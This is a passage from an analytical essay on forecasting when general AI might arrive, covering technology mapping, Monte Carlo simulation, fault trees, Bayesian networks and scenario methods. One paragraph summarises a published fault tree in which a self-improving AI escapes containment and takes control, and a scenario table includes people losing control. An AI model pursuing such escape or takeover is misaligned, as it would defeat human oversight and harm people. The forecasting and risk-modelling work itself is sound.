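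Next, the forecaster picks out the first-order nodes, the technologies that people can forecast directly. Gruetzemacher suggests forecasting these with a Delphi study, a prediction market (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) or superforecasting, which pools the estimates of people with excellent forecasting records. Each forecast has to spread probability over a range of dates. An expert can name the years by which the technology has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and the forecaster then fits a smooth curve to the three answers.

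A Monte Carlo simulation produces the dates for all the remaining nodes. The computer picks a random date for each first-order node, with more likely dates picked more often, and follows the arrows to work out when the later technologies arrive. It repeats this thousands of times. If general AI arrives by 2035 in 4,000 of 10,000 runs, its estimated probability of arriving by then is 40 percent.

The first-order nodes need to be close to the present. Gruetzemacher notes that even superforecasting does no better than a coin toss on events more than five years away. A technology that most experts expect in the 2040s therefore belongs further along the map, after nearer ones. Its date will still be very uncertain, but readers can see which judgements it depends on.

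### The four-box map with dates

In the invented map, general AI (G) requires either both A (reliable month-long work) and B (learning that persists after deployment), or C alone (AI that runs AI research). We can add invented dates by supposing that each of A, B and C is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035, independently of the others.

In one run, the computer might draw mid-2029 for A, early 2033 for B and late 2030 for C. The route through A and B would not be complete until early 2033, but C would open the other route sooner, so G would arrive in late 2030.

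The averages can be worked out by hand. Dates picked at random divide a period into gaps that are equal on average. Two dates divide the eight years into three gaps averaging two years and eight months, so the later date falls, on average, five years and four months after the start of 2027. The average for the route through A and B is therefore 2032.3, or about the end of April 2032. The average for C alone is the middle of the period, 2031.0.

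With all three technologies, the four gaps average two years each, so the average dates are 2029.0 for the earliest, 2031.0 for the middle one and 2033.0 for the latest. C is equally likely to be the earliest, the middle or the latest.

| Position of C | What completes a route first | Average date of G |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | C | 2029.0 |
| Middle | C, because A or B is still missing | 2031.0 |
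| Latest | A and B, when the second of them arrives | 2031.0 |

The average of the three rows is 2030.3, and C is the winning route in two of them, or two thirds of the runs. G arrives earlier on average than it would by either route alone, because when one route is delayed, the other can finish first. A forecaster who used only each technology's average date would miss this, since all three average 2031.0 and both routes would appear to finish then.

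By the start of 2029, a quarter of the period has passed, so each technology has a 25 percent chance of existing. The chance that A and B both exist is a quarter of a quarter, or 6.25 percent. The chance that neither route is complete is 0.9375 × 0.75, or about 70 percent, so the chance of G is about 30 percent.

More runs would make a simulation's results more precise, but they wouldn't correct errors in the map. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of 30 percent would usually be within one percentage point of the exact answer the map implies, but a wrong arrow can cause a much larger error.

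### How mistakes in the map change the date

Each row below changes one thing about the example. D and E are further technologies with the same range of dates as the others.

| Change | Average date of G | Chance of G by the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030.3 | 30% |
| D is a third route, enough on its own | 2029.4 | 47% |
| C works only together with E | 2031.3 | 12% |
| A, B and C always arrive together | 2031.0 | 25% |
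| A and B always arrive together, C separately | 2029.7 | 44% |
| C also requires A | 2031.7 | 11% |

Forgetting a route makes the map's date too late. General AI arrives when the first route is complete, so an extra route can bring it forward but can't delay it. Forgetting a prerequisite makes the date too early, because a route has to wait for its slowest part. People who map something nobody has built will probably make both mistakes, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

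The date can also be too early if the forecaster treats technologies as independent when the same events could affect them all. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan could delay A, B and C together, and a surge of investment could speed up all three. Independent dates give G several chances to arrive early. If all three dates move together, G has only one chance, so its average date returns to 2031.0 and the probability that it arrives by the start of 2029 falls to 25 percent.

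But dependence within a route has the opposite effect. If A and B always arrive together, there is no wait for the second one, and the average date of G moves earlier, to 2029.7. The forecaster therefore has to work out which technologies share a cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly related.

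The last row of the table adds an arrow that the example map leaves out. If AI can't run research until it can do month-long tasks, both routes need A, and the chance of general AI by the start of 2029 falls from 30 to 11 percent. Discussing that arrow for half an hour could easily improve the forecast more than another survey about dates.

### What the forecaster decides alone

Gruetzemacher says that the forecaster running the process mostly does the work of breaking up the inputs and combining the answers, and has plenty of room for personal judgement. The forecaster chooses what each expert sees, which technologies to merge, and which nodes people can forecast directly.

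This is a weakness because readers can't separate the experts' opinions from the forecaster's. Suppose the forecaster has to reduce 40 technologies to 12 and decides that B is only a detail of A. The map then shows either A or C as enough for general AI, and the chance of reaching it by the start of 2029 rises from 30 to 44 percent, although no expert has changed an estimate. A forecaster who already expects general AI soon may be more likely to see B as a detail.

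Publishing the discarded nodes and asking the experts to check the final map would both help. Having two forecasters distil the same material separately would be a better safeguard, but it would take more work. If one map gave 2031 and the other 2040, the nine-year gap would show readers how much the result depended on the forecaster.

Some existing techniques could replace part of the forecaster's judgement. In the Cooke method, which Gruetzemacher describes, experts answer test questions, and those who estimate their own uncertainty well get more weight. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) drew 75 questions about AI risk from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. The answers to these questions should be informative in a way that forecasters can measure. A JDM team could use similar interviews to decide which nodes to keep.

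### The holistic framework and its cost

JDM is at the centre of Gruetzemacher's "holistic framework", a forecasting process that an organisation could repeat every year. Gruetzemacher considers tech mining, progress indicators, interviews and surveys more or less essential to the framework. The mapping workshop, Delphi studies, prediction markets and superforecasting are optional.

Forecasters use the results of each round to choose better questions for the next one. Planners combine the results with the political and economic factors that a technology map leaves out. Planners might write three or four conventional scenarios for politicians and the public, and use List's original form of scenario network mapping for details that could be too sensitive to publish. They could also use a role-playing game to refine the scenarios and train the people who will make decisions.

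Gruetzemacher says all this would be expensive. JDM needs many experts and someone skilled in forecasting, and a project of any reasonable size probably needs a team. Gruetzemacher suggests keeping senior forecasters as advisers and giving most of the work to people early in their careers. A wealthy charity could pay the experts properly, while others might offer a gift card, or pay for lodging if experts add a workshop to a conference trip. Reaching experts can take a lot of travel. Gruetzemacher went to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for the doctorate, according to *Ross Gruetzemacher*, a profile on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre for existential risk.

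Gruetzemacher calls the reliance on experts both a weakness and one of the method's greatest strengths. It is a weakness because an organisation may have access to few experts, or only to its own. Gruetzemacher counts it as a strength because statistical methods don't work well for unprecedented events. That explains why a forecaster might have to ask experts, but it doesn't show that their answers are any good.

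To find out, Gruetzemacher proposes a trial that includes some forecasts that can be checked within one to three years. If these were no more accurate than forecasts from existing methods, the argument for JDM would depend on its benefits for planning. The test is sensible, but the same paper calls the new techniques "clearly better" for forecasting general AI, although no one had yet run the test. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited other researchers to try variations on the framework or propose something entirely new.

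### The forecasts from 2018

Gruetzemacher's 2020 dissertation reported forecasts from two of the techniques it demonstrated. The forecasts from the study's survey are now old enough to begin checking. They are the kind of input a forecaster would use in JDM, and they did not come from a map.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked about the share of all the tasks people do for pay that AI could feasibly do at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5 percent of them.

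| Median forecast | Years from 2018 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 40% of paid tasks | 5 | 2023 |
| AI can do 60% of paid tasks | 10 | 2028 |
| Even chance that AI systems together can do 90% | 25 | 2043 |
| Even chance that one broadly capable system can do 90% | 32.5 | About 2051 |
| Even chance that AI can do 99%, with one system or many | 50 | 2068 |

The forecast for 2023 was probably too high. The best language models of that summer wrote fluently but made too many mistakes to work unsupervised, and robots could do few of the physical tasks people are paid to do. But the respondents' estimate for 2018 seems high too, so they may have been generous about what AI could "feasibly" do.

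A straight line between the forecasts for 2023 and 2028 gives about 53 percent for late 2026. That is plausible for work done at a computer but looks too high for work done by hand. Nobody has a complete list of paid tasks, so the exact share is open to dispute.

The long-range forecasts now look late. The survey gave an even chance of a single system that could do 90 percent of paid tasks by around 2051, about 18 years later than the Metaculus median for general AI as of early 2026. Such a system would be close to general AI, so the difference in definitions is probably too small to explain the gap.

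Survey participants at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty than those at the two general conferences, so a forecaster using JDM who recruited only there would get an earlier and more confident map. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also included four questions about near-term events, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021, to measure how well experts judged their own uncertainty. Gruetzemacher later wrote that a substantial proportion of AI experts' forecasts were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave didn't match how often such events happen.

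Finally, 15 of the 164 respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee counted as "never". A simulation has to allow for such answers, because discarding them would make the map's dates too early. If C had a one in five chance of never arriving, and otherwise kept its range of dates, the chance of general AI by the start of 2029 would be 25 percent instead of 30 percent.

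### Fault trees and influence diagrams

Engineers put probabilities on networks long before JDM. To build a fault tree, they start with a failure, such as a damaged reactor core, and work back through the events that could cause it. The tree's AND and OR gates mean the same as the marks for "all needed" and "any one is enough" on a technology map. As Jackson and colleagues recount, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors was the first to use fault trees on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident.

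The four-box map is a fault tree like those used for reactors, with general AI in place of the accident. A and B meet at an AND gate, and their route meets C at an OR gate. If each technology has a 25 percent chance of arriving by the start of 2029, the probability is 6.25 percent at the AND gate and 30 percent for general AI. An engineer would call the two routes "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that are enough to produce the result. A basic fault tree covers one date at a time, while a simulation covers the whole range of dates.

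*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a disaster in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and takes control. The disaster requires six conditions, including that people build such a self-improving "seed AI", that attempts to contain it fail, and that attempts to give it safe goals fail.

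The part about building the seed AI is a small map of routes. It has an OR gate for a new design, whole brain emulation or something else. The new design could be an AI with general intelligence, one that is poor at most things but excellent at AI research, one based partly on the brain, or something else. C in the example is close to the specialist in AI research.

The boxes for "something else" help guard against forgotten routes, but they are the hardest to assign probabilities to, because experts can't assess a design that nobody has thought of. A forecaster could at least try several values and report how much the date changes. Barrett and Baum did not give probabilities for any of the boxes, because many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

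They also introduced a gate labelled "AND/OR?" for junctions where nobody knows whether all the conditions are necessary. A modeller can calculate the result both ways and assign a probability to each version. In the four-box map, if either A or B alone were enough, the chance of general AI by the start of 2029 would be 58 percent. A group that thought the two versions equally likely would average this with the original 30 percent and get 44 percent. That would be more honest than choosing one version, but the group should publish all three numbers, because readers can't see the disagreement from the average alone.

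Barrett and Baum added influence diagrams to show the effects of decisions. These diagrams include boxes for choices people can make. One choice is to set up review boards that judge how risky a research project is. Separate arrows run from the boards to each type of seed AI because the boards might work better against some types than others. For instance, a board might easily spot a large project to imitate the brain but miss an AI that emerged from a network of existing systems.

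With dates on the map, a government could estimate what such a decision would achieve. If the government could block C completely, only the route through A and B would remain. The average arrival date of general AI would move from 2030.3 to 2032.3, and the chance of it arriving by the start of 2029 would fall from 30 to 6 percent. The government could then ask whether a two-year delay would be worth the cost of enforcement.

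*Risk assessment at AGI companies* points out that fault trees reduce causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. They therefore can't represent a technology that improves gradually, or AI that speeds up research on the next AI. Jackson and colleagues add that the method assumes people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much easier for a reactor than for an AI system used for almost anything.

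### Mapping the arguments

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) mapped the disagreements in the debate about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, David Manheim (2021) describes it as an attempt to connect the main hypotheses in that debate and turn the resulting map into software that can use probabilities. The team expanded an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using a literature review and the help of experts (*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, 2022).

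The boxes on the left of the map cover progress in hardware, AI and neuroscience, along with arguments by analogy, such as what human evolution implies about how hard intelligence is to create. They lead to boxes about how and when high-level AI might arrive, which lead in turn to different kinds of catastrophe. The team planned to let users replace any expert's estimate with their own and see how the results changed.

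An arrow in MTAIR means that learning about one thing should change the estimate for another, whether or not one causes the other. For example, a falling barometer raises the estimated chance of a storm, but breaking the barometer wouldn't prevent the storm. A planner who wants to know what would happen if a government blocked a technology needs causal arrows, and some arrows in MTAIR may not be causal.

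*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes pile sorting, an exercise in which experts arrange cards with terms from AI safety into groups and explain their choices. The team, which included Gruetzemacher, decided to find out what experts meant by terms such as "high-level machine intelligence" before asking them for numbers. By 2021 they had tried the exercise only among themselves, and they had not worked out how to summarise the results without long discussion. A JDM team could still use it to check that all its experts mean the same thing by B.

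MTAIR's designers also wanted to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the possibility that the model has the wrong structure or that long-term forecasts are worthless. Suppose a team gives the four-box map a weight of 80 percent and gives the other 20 percent to a colleague's estimate, which is a 10 percent chance of general AI by the start of 2029. The combined estimate is about 26 percent. The 80 percent weight is a guess, but leaving it out would mean trusting the map completely.

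### Updating the probabilities

MTAIR's structure resembles a Bayesian network. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines this as a network in which nodes stand for events or states and arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The main attraction is that users can update the whole network when they learn something new.

If none of the technologies in the four-box map exists at the start of 2029, six years of the period remain and the average date of general AI becomes 2031.5. If A had just arrived, the average would be 2031.0, only six months earlier, because general AI would still need B or C. So on this map, the arrival of A should change a planner's expectations only slightly, even if a newspaper reports it as a breakthrough.

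These networks can require many estimates. Without AND and OR marks, a yes-or-no node with three arrows into it needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a node with six arrows needs 64. Few experts would answer 64 questions about one node carefully. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, list getting well-calibrated estimates among the main obstacles.

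Language models can fill in the values faster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents attacks as Bayesian networks, uses language models to help produce the values, and draws random samples to get the results. Modellers can check some of these values against past cyberattacks, but they have no similar record for checking a map of the routes to general AI.

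## Reducing many combinations to a few scenarios

A map with ten open questions and five possible answers to each implies 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different futures. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than 18 years nonstop. A published set rarely has more than ten scenarios, so the number must be cut by a factor of about a million, and readers will never learn about most of the futures left out.

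### Striking out pairs that can't coexist

Morphological analysis, founded by the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, is a systematic way to reduce the number of combinations. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes the modern, computer-aided version. A group lists the questions that matter to a problem, called dimensions, and the possible answers to each, called values. For every pair of values from different dimensions, the group judges whether both could be true in the same future. If they couldn't, a computer deletes every combination that contains the pair. The group then clusters similar remaining combinations into scenarios.

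Suppose a group uses three dimensions with three values each:

| Dimension | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves AI most? | Larger training runs | Better algorithms | AI that does research |
| What does the largest training run cost? | Under $10 million | $10 million to $10 billion | Over $10 billion |
| Who leads? | One company, by over a year | Several companies | A government |

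There are 27 combinations. Larger training runs can't be the main source of progress if even the largest costs under $10 million, because the leading companies already spend far more than that. Ruling out this pair removes three combinations, one for each answer to "Who leads?", and leaves 24. The group might also decide that no company could stay a year ahead if training were that cheap, because hundreds of rivals could afford to copy it. That pair also occurs in three combinations, but the first step already removed one of them, so 22 remain.

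In this small example the group has to judge 27 pairs, so it could as easily read all 27 combinations. The method saves work on larger problems. Ritchey (2015) explains in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that each new dimension multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows much more slowly. Ten questions with five answers each produce only 1,125 pairs, which a group could judge in about 19 hours at a minute each. Each pair the group struck out would rule out 390,625 combinations.

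Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair. Some pairs are contradictory by definition. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, a policy of building only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs, such as "earthquake" and "prevent the hazard from occurring", conflict with what people know about the world. Still others are possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment without training for this reason.

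A group mapping general AI should be wary of that third reason. If it strikes out "a company releases a dangerous system" because no company should do so, it removes a future that a regulator needs to think about. Ritchey advises groups to label such judgements clearly and write down the reason for every pair.

Ritchey reports that the method typically removes 90 to 99 percent of the combinations. That would still leave about 98,000 to 977,000 of the 9.8 million. Even more could easily remain for general AI, because Ritchey also finds that groups can rule out very little about the distant future. A user can avoid reading the whole list by fixing one or two answers and having the computer display the compatible answers to the other questions.

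Another remedy is to split the problem into separate tables. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed scenarios for the next thousand years to help astronomers look for signs of technology on other planets. They used one table for society and another for technology. The society table had two kinds of economy, four kinds of government and two kinds of social structure, which gives 16 combinations. After removing inconsistent combinations and merging similar ones, they had ten scenarios. Only one included growth fast enough to lead to interstellar expansion, a future that some earlier searches for alien technology had taken as their model.

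### What pairs miss

Judging boxes in pairs doesn't work well for the junctions on a technology map. In the four-box map, general AI (G) requires either both A (month-long work) and B (lasting learning), or C (automated AI research) alone. If each box is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations. Only eight are consistent with the map, because whether G is present depends entirely on A, B and C.

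A group judging pairs would strike out "C present, G absent", which removes four combinations and leaves 12. It would miss the other four impossible ones. For example, A and B can't both be present while G is absent, but every pair in that combination is acceptable. A can exist without G if B is missing, B can exist without G if A is missing, and A and B can exist together. The group would have to judge sets of three to find the mistake, and a large map has far more of those than pairs.

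The method also doesn't record causal direction. Ritchey specifies that the group judges only whether two values are compatible, not whether one causes the other. A combination containing A, B and C therefore doesn't show whether C came first and produced the others. If a technology map already exists, it is better to have the computer apply the map's arrows and "all needed" marks directly, and to use pair judgements for the political and economic questions the map leaves out.

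### Fifteen million combinations and a survey

The fullest application to advanced AI is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, who all worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States. They chose 14 dimensions in three groups. Six concern the technology, including how capable it becomes, how quickly it changes and how widely it spreads. Three concern competition and the main risks, and five concern control, including safety techniques, international rules and who builds the first advanced system.

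Each dimension has three or four values, which Kilian and colleagues call conditions. They give the total number of conditions as 47, but their table lists 46, and 46 also gives their figure of 15,116,544 combinations.

Morphological studies usually gather one small group in a room. Kilian and colleagues thought the subject was too disputed for that, so they ran a survey, approaching university groups, AI companies, risk specialists, and online AI safety forums. Participants rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. The survey received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact.

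A "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or less, had the highest impact score, 88 out of 100. An AI arms race scored 86. The condition with the highest likelihood score, 78, was that the United States, Europe or a close ally would develop the first advanced system.

These likelihood scores are not probabilities. For the arrival of advanced AI, participants gave 42 to "under 20 years", 66 to "20 to 40 years" and 43 to "over 40 years", which adds up to 151 rather than 100. The answers are also old. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in a large survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

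Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging their separate likelihood scores. Human-level AI scored 51 and a competitive race to develop it scored 55, so the pair scored 53. This is a serious flaw, because two conditions can't be more likely to occur together than either one is to occur. If the scores were probabilities and the conditions were independent, the chance of both would be 28 percent. Averaging also doesn't measure whether two conditions are compatible, so a contradictory pair can score as well as a sensible one.

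Kilian and colleagues say they removed inconsistent and redundant pairs and kept 1,120. But 46 conditions can form only 1,035 different pairs, so the total probably includes some pairs twice. They then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts items with similar numbers into as many groups as the user requests. They settled on four groups and wrote a scenario for each.

| Scenario | What happens | Arrival of advanced AI | Assessment |
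|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and AI stays weak but widely available | After about 2062 | Low to moderate impact, medium to low likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | A few large companies develop AI faster than institutions can adapt | 2042 to 2062 | One of the more plausible futures |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General ability emerges from many linked AI agents | 2042 to 2062 | Low impact, somewhat to very likely |
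| Emergence | AI improves suddenly in a secretive programme outside the West | Before 2042 | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

The scenarios are easy to tell apart, and a grid based on speed and concentration might have left out Shadow Intelligent Networks. But the algorithm grouped pairs by how likely and how serious they seemed, so conditions could end up in the same scenario because their scores were similar, not because one would lead to the other.

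Kilian and colleagues report several problems with the survey. Many experts found it hard to answer the impact questions with confidence because they required speculation and value judgements, which may explain why so few people completed them. People with only basic knowledge of AI safety gave scattered and often extreme ratings. Some participants objected that the conditions within a dimension were not always mutually exclusive. For example, they had to rate power-seeking and badly specified goals as alternative technical risks, although one system could have both. Kilian and colleagues told participants to judge each condition separately and to treat the exercise as a ranking rather than a prediction, which they say helped.

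Those instructions made the survey easier to complete but meant that nobody rated any combinations. A future study could use a survey to choose the 20 or 30 pairs that matter most, then ask a smaller group of experts how likely each pair is.

### Five scenarios with two endings each

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, relied much more on discussion. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios written mainly for policymakers. The web version, *The future of AI*, arranges them along two axes. One is whether AI that does research drives rapid progress or progress is gradual and levels off. The other is whether one dominant developer controls advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

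| Scenario | What happens | The two endings | Starting growth of the largest training run, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses | Cheap, useful AI for everyone, or a wave of cyberattacks | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable AI agents | Digital workers drive growth, or companies become too powerful to challenge | 3 times |
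| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Controlled progress, or a pause that competition undermines | 3.25 times |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | War, or a long standoff | 3.25 times |
| Take-off | AI speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence | People lose control, or development spreads across more countries and developers | 3.5 times |

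The two axes were a late simplification, according to the team's account of its method on the Centre for Future Generations website. The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It set aside some, such as a shortage of chips, because they mainly acted through other factors, and others, such as job losses, because they mainly followed from other factors. That left nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations.

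The team defined the nine questions more precisely than Kilian and colleagues defined their conditions. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as achieved when AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. An observer could later check whether this had happened, though perhaps only from inside an AI company.

The team then discarded pairs and sets of three that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not give AI such priority before it brought very rapid gains. This is doubtful, because governments also race for technologies they only expect to work. The United States started the Manhattan Project years before anyone had built an atomic bomb.

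The team also excluded a future it considered plausible, in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is reasonable for a warning exercise, but a politician deciding whether to restrict such models would see them cause harm in the scenarios more often than not. The published rule also contradicts the team's explanation, because it removes the combination in which safeguards against misuse fail.

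The team describes four exclusions, which together would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. It reduced these to about ten by discussing which stories differed enough to matter for policy. The team's judgement therefore narrowed the set by a larger factor than the logical filter did.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team left out people with direct ties to industry to keep the group independent of commercial interests, but this also meant the group lacked some knowledge of the newest systems. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and joined structured feedback sessions in November, and some sent written comments as late as April 2025. Specialists answered questions about their own fields, such as biological weapons or AI in China.

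The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts who commented thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both endings. Two of the experts, including Kokotajlo, came from the organisation behind AI 2027, so any resemblance between Take-off and that storyline is not independent evidence for either.

The team decided against giving the scenarios probabilities. It does not present its work as "a universally replicable method" and says the approach may not suit other studies. This limits how readers can use the result. Another team could start with the same nine questions and arrive at five different scenarios, and nobody could show that either set followed from the analysis. Kilian and colleagues' calculation is easier to repeat, but repeating it would reproduce the error in the averages.

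### What a grid gains and what it hides

A minister can remember "Arms Race" and "Diplomacy" after one meeting and ask whether a proposed law would work in both, which would be impractical with 512 rows of yes-or-no answers or a map of 45 boxes. Governments seem to want short sets of scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six uncertainties into five scenarios and leaves out policy responses so that officials can test their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that vary along one dimension, from stalled progress to AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks by 2030.

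The choice of axes can exclude possible futures before anyone writes the scenarios. In *N-Factorial Scenarios*, Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) point out that the two ends of an axis are often not true opposites. They took a published grid about digital technology, treated each of its four ends as a separate yes-or-no question, and got 16 combinations, of which the grid showed four. Some of the missing combinations make little sense, so saying that the grid missed 75 percent overstates the loss. But the criticism applies to an axis that runs from one dominant developer to several competing ones, because several developers could also cooperate. The Centre for Future Generations needed a fifth scenario for a grid with four squares, which suggests that two axes were not enough.

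For anyone interested in the routes to general AI, the bigger loss is technological detail. In the table of five scenarios, Diplomacy and Arms Race start with the same growth in training runs and differ mostly in their politics. Plateau rests on several technical and financial assumptions: good training data runs out, AI agents fail at long tasks, companies are slow to adopt AI, and investors lose interest. The story doesn't show whether any one of these would be enough to stall progress or whether all of them are needed. On a technology map, the mapmaker would have to specify this.

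The links between scenarios disappear too. In the second ending of Plateau, a huge training run in 2027 unexpectedly produces an agent that works reliably for much longer, which is a step towards A in the four-box map. The same event could just as well lead into Big AI or Take-off, and a network would need only one more arrow to show this. List made a similar complaint about conventional scenarios.

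This matters when part of a scenario turns out to be wrong. Plateau has AI capabilities levelling off by late 2026, which has not happened. Its warning about criminals using freely available models for cyberattacks does not depend on a plateau, and if anything, faster progress makes it more urgent. But a reader who sensibly discards the scenario might discard the warning too.

If a team builds the network first and then groups the combinations by which route is complete, it can keep the routes and much of the readability. This sorts the eight consistent combinations in the four-box map into four scenarios. The last column uses the invented dates, which give A, B and C each a 25 percent chance of existing by the start of 2029.

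| Scenario | Combinations | Chance at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| No route is complete | 3 | 70% |
| Only the route through C is complete | 3 | 23% |
| Only the route through A and B is complete | 1 | 5% |
| Both routes are complete | 1 | 2% |

The number of combinations in a scenario is a poor guide to its probability, since two of the scenarios contain three combinations each but one is three times as likely as the other. A minister could remember the four scenarios as easily as the squares of a grid, and an adviser asked why general AI might arrive through C could point to the boxes on the map.

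## Where the routes divide

Most recent surveys of the routes to general AI are essays rather than maps, but the disagreements they describe can serve as branch points on a map. Sarma and colleagues name three "cruxes", questions on which different answers lead experts to different forecasts: whether today's methods are enough for general AI, how fast AI would improve after reaching human level on key tasks, and how fast it would spread through the economy. A technical map can leave out the third question because economic spread comes after the last step it shows.

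Genewein and colleagues assume that general AI, the endpoint of such a map, already exists, and they describe four routes from there to superintelligence. They do not forecast how general AI will arrive, but much of their evidence concerns present systems and is also relevant to that earlier stage.

### Whether larger versions of present systems are enough

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is an example of what Sarma and colleagues call a "scaling maximalist". Scaling maximalists expect more computing power and small improvements to bring today's designs to general AI by the early 2030s. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

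Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that models trained to predict the next word can't reach human level because they lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. He proposes a design that learns abstract representations by observation, and left Meta in January 2026 to found a company, AMI Labs (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). The writer and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sceptical and doubts how far deep learning itself can go. Sarma and colleagues associate the milder doubts with AGI arriving between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the stronger ones with the 2050s or later.

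Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe won't reach general AI. Most of the missing parts they list are ones many researchers are already trying to add to present systems, such as better memory and learning that continues after training, so the consensus favours LeCun less than it seems to. Genewein and colleagues call these additions "evolutions" and reserve "paradigm shift" for a completely new design or training method. A map that branches only on whether scaling is enough could therefore put two people who agree about the work ahead on opposite branches. For the four-box map, a better question is whether engineers can add B (learning that persists after deployment) to present systems or will have to replace them.

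Even the scaling route relies on new ideas. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing can do. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. Without the better algorithms, the figure would be less than four.

The best recent evidence favours people who expected present methods to go further. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations,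 which describe how fluids flow.

The proof doesn't settle the question, because a computer can check mathematics in a way it can't check most paid work. Sarma and colleagues would look at training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and at whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks. Genewein and colleagues also describe an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models can recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw observation. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could develop general relativity. This is a thought experiment, and far too little text survives from that period to train a model of modern scale.

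If larger systems are enough, the boxes to watch are chips, electricity and money. If they aren't, the map needs a box for an invention that nobody can yet describe. Some sceptics hold that present systems also lack the creativity to invent their successors. In that case, people would have to find the new design before the route through C (AI that runs AI research) could open.

### Whether AI comes to do most AI research

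Sarma and colleagues distinguish three views of what happens as AI takes over its own development. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others, following the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a single company. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back even after AI can do all the research.

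According to Genewein and colleagues, keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, because the easier discoveries came first. Training that many people would take years. But if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, then by their figures a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months.

This comparison leaves out experiments. Artificial researchers would have to test their ideas, and the tests would use chips that could otherwise run more researchers. Some tests, such as making a new chip and measuring its performance, also take a fixed amount of time. A company with 18 times as many researchers but the same capacity for experiments might therefore progress only a little faster.

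AI already does useful parts of the work. Genewein and colleagues cite a system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, a core operation in AI training, and improved the circuits of chips in production. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

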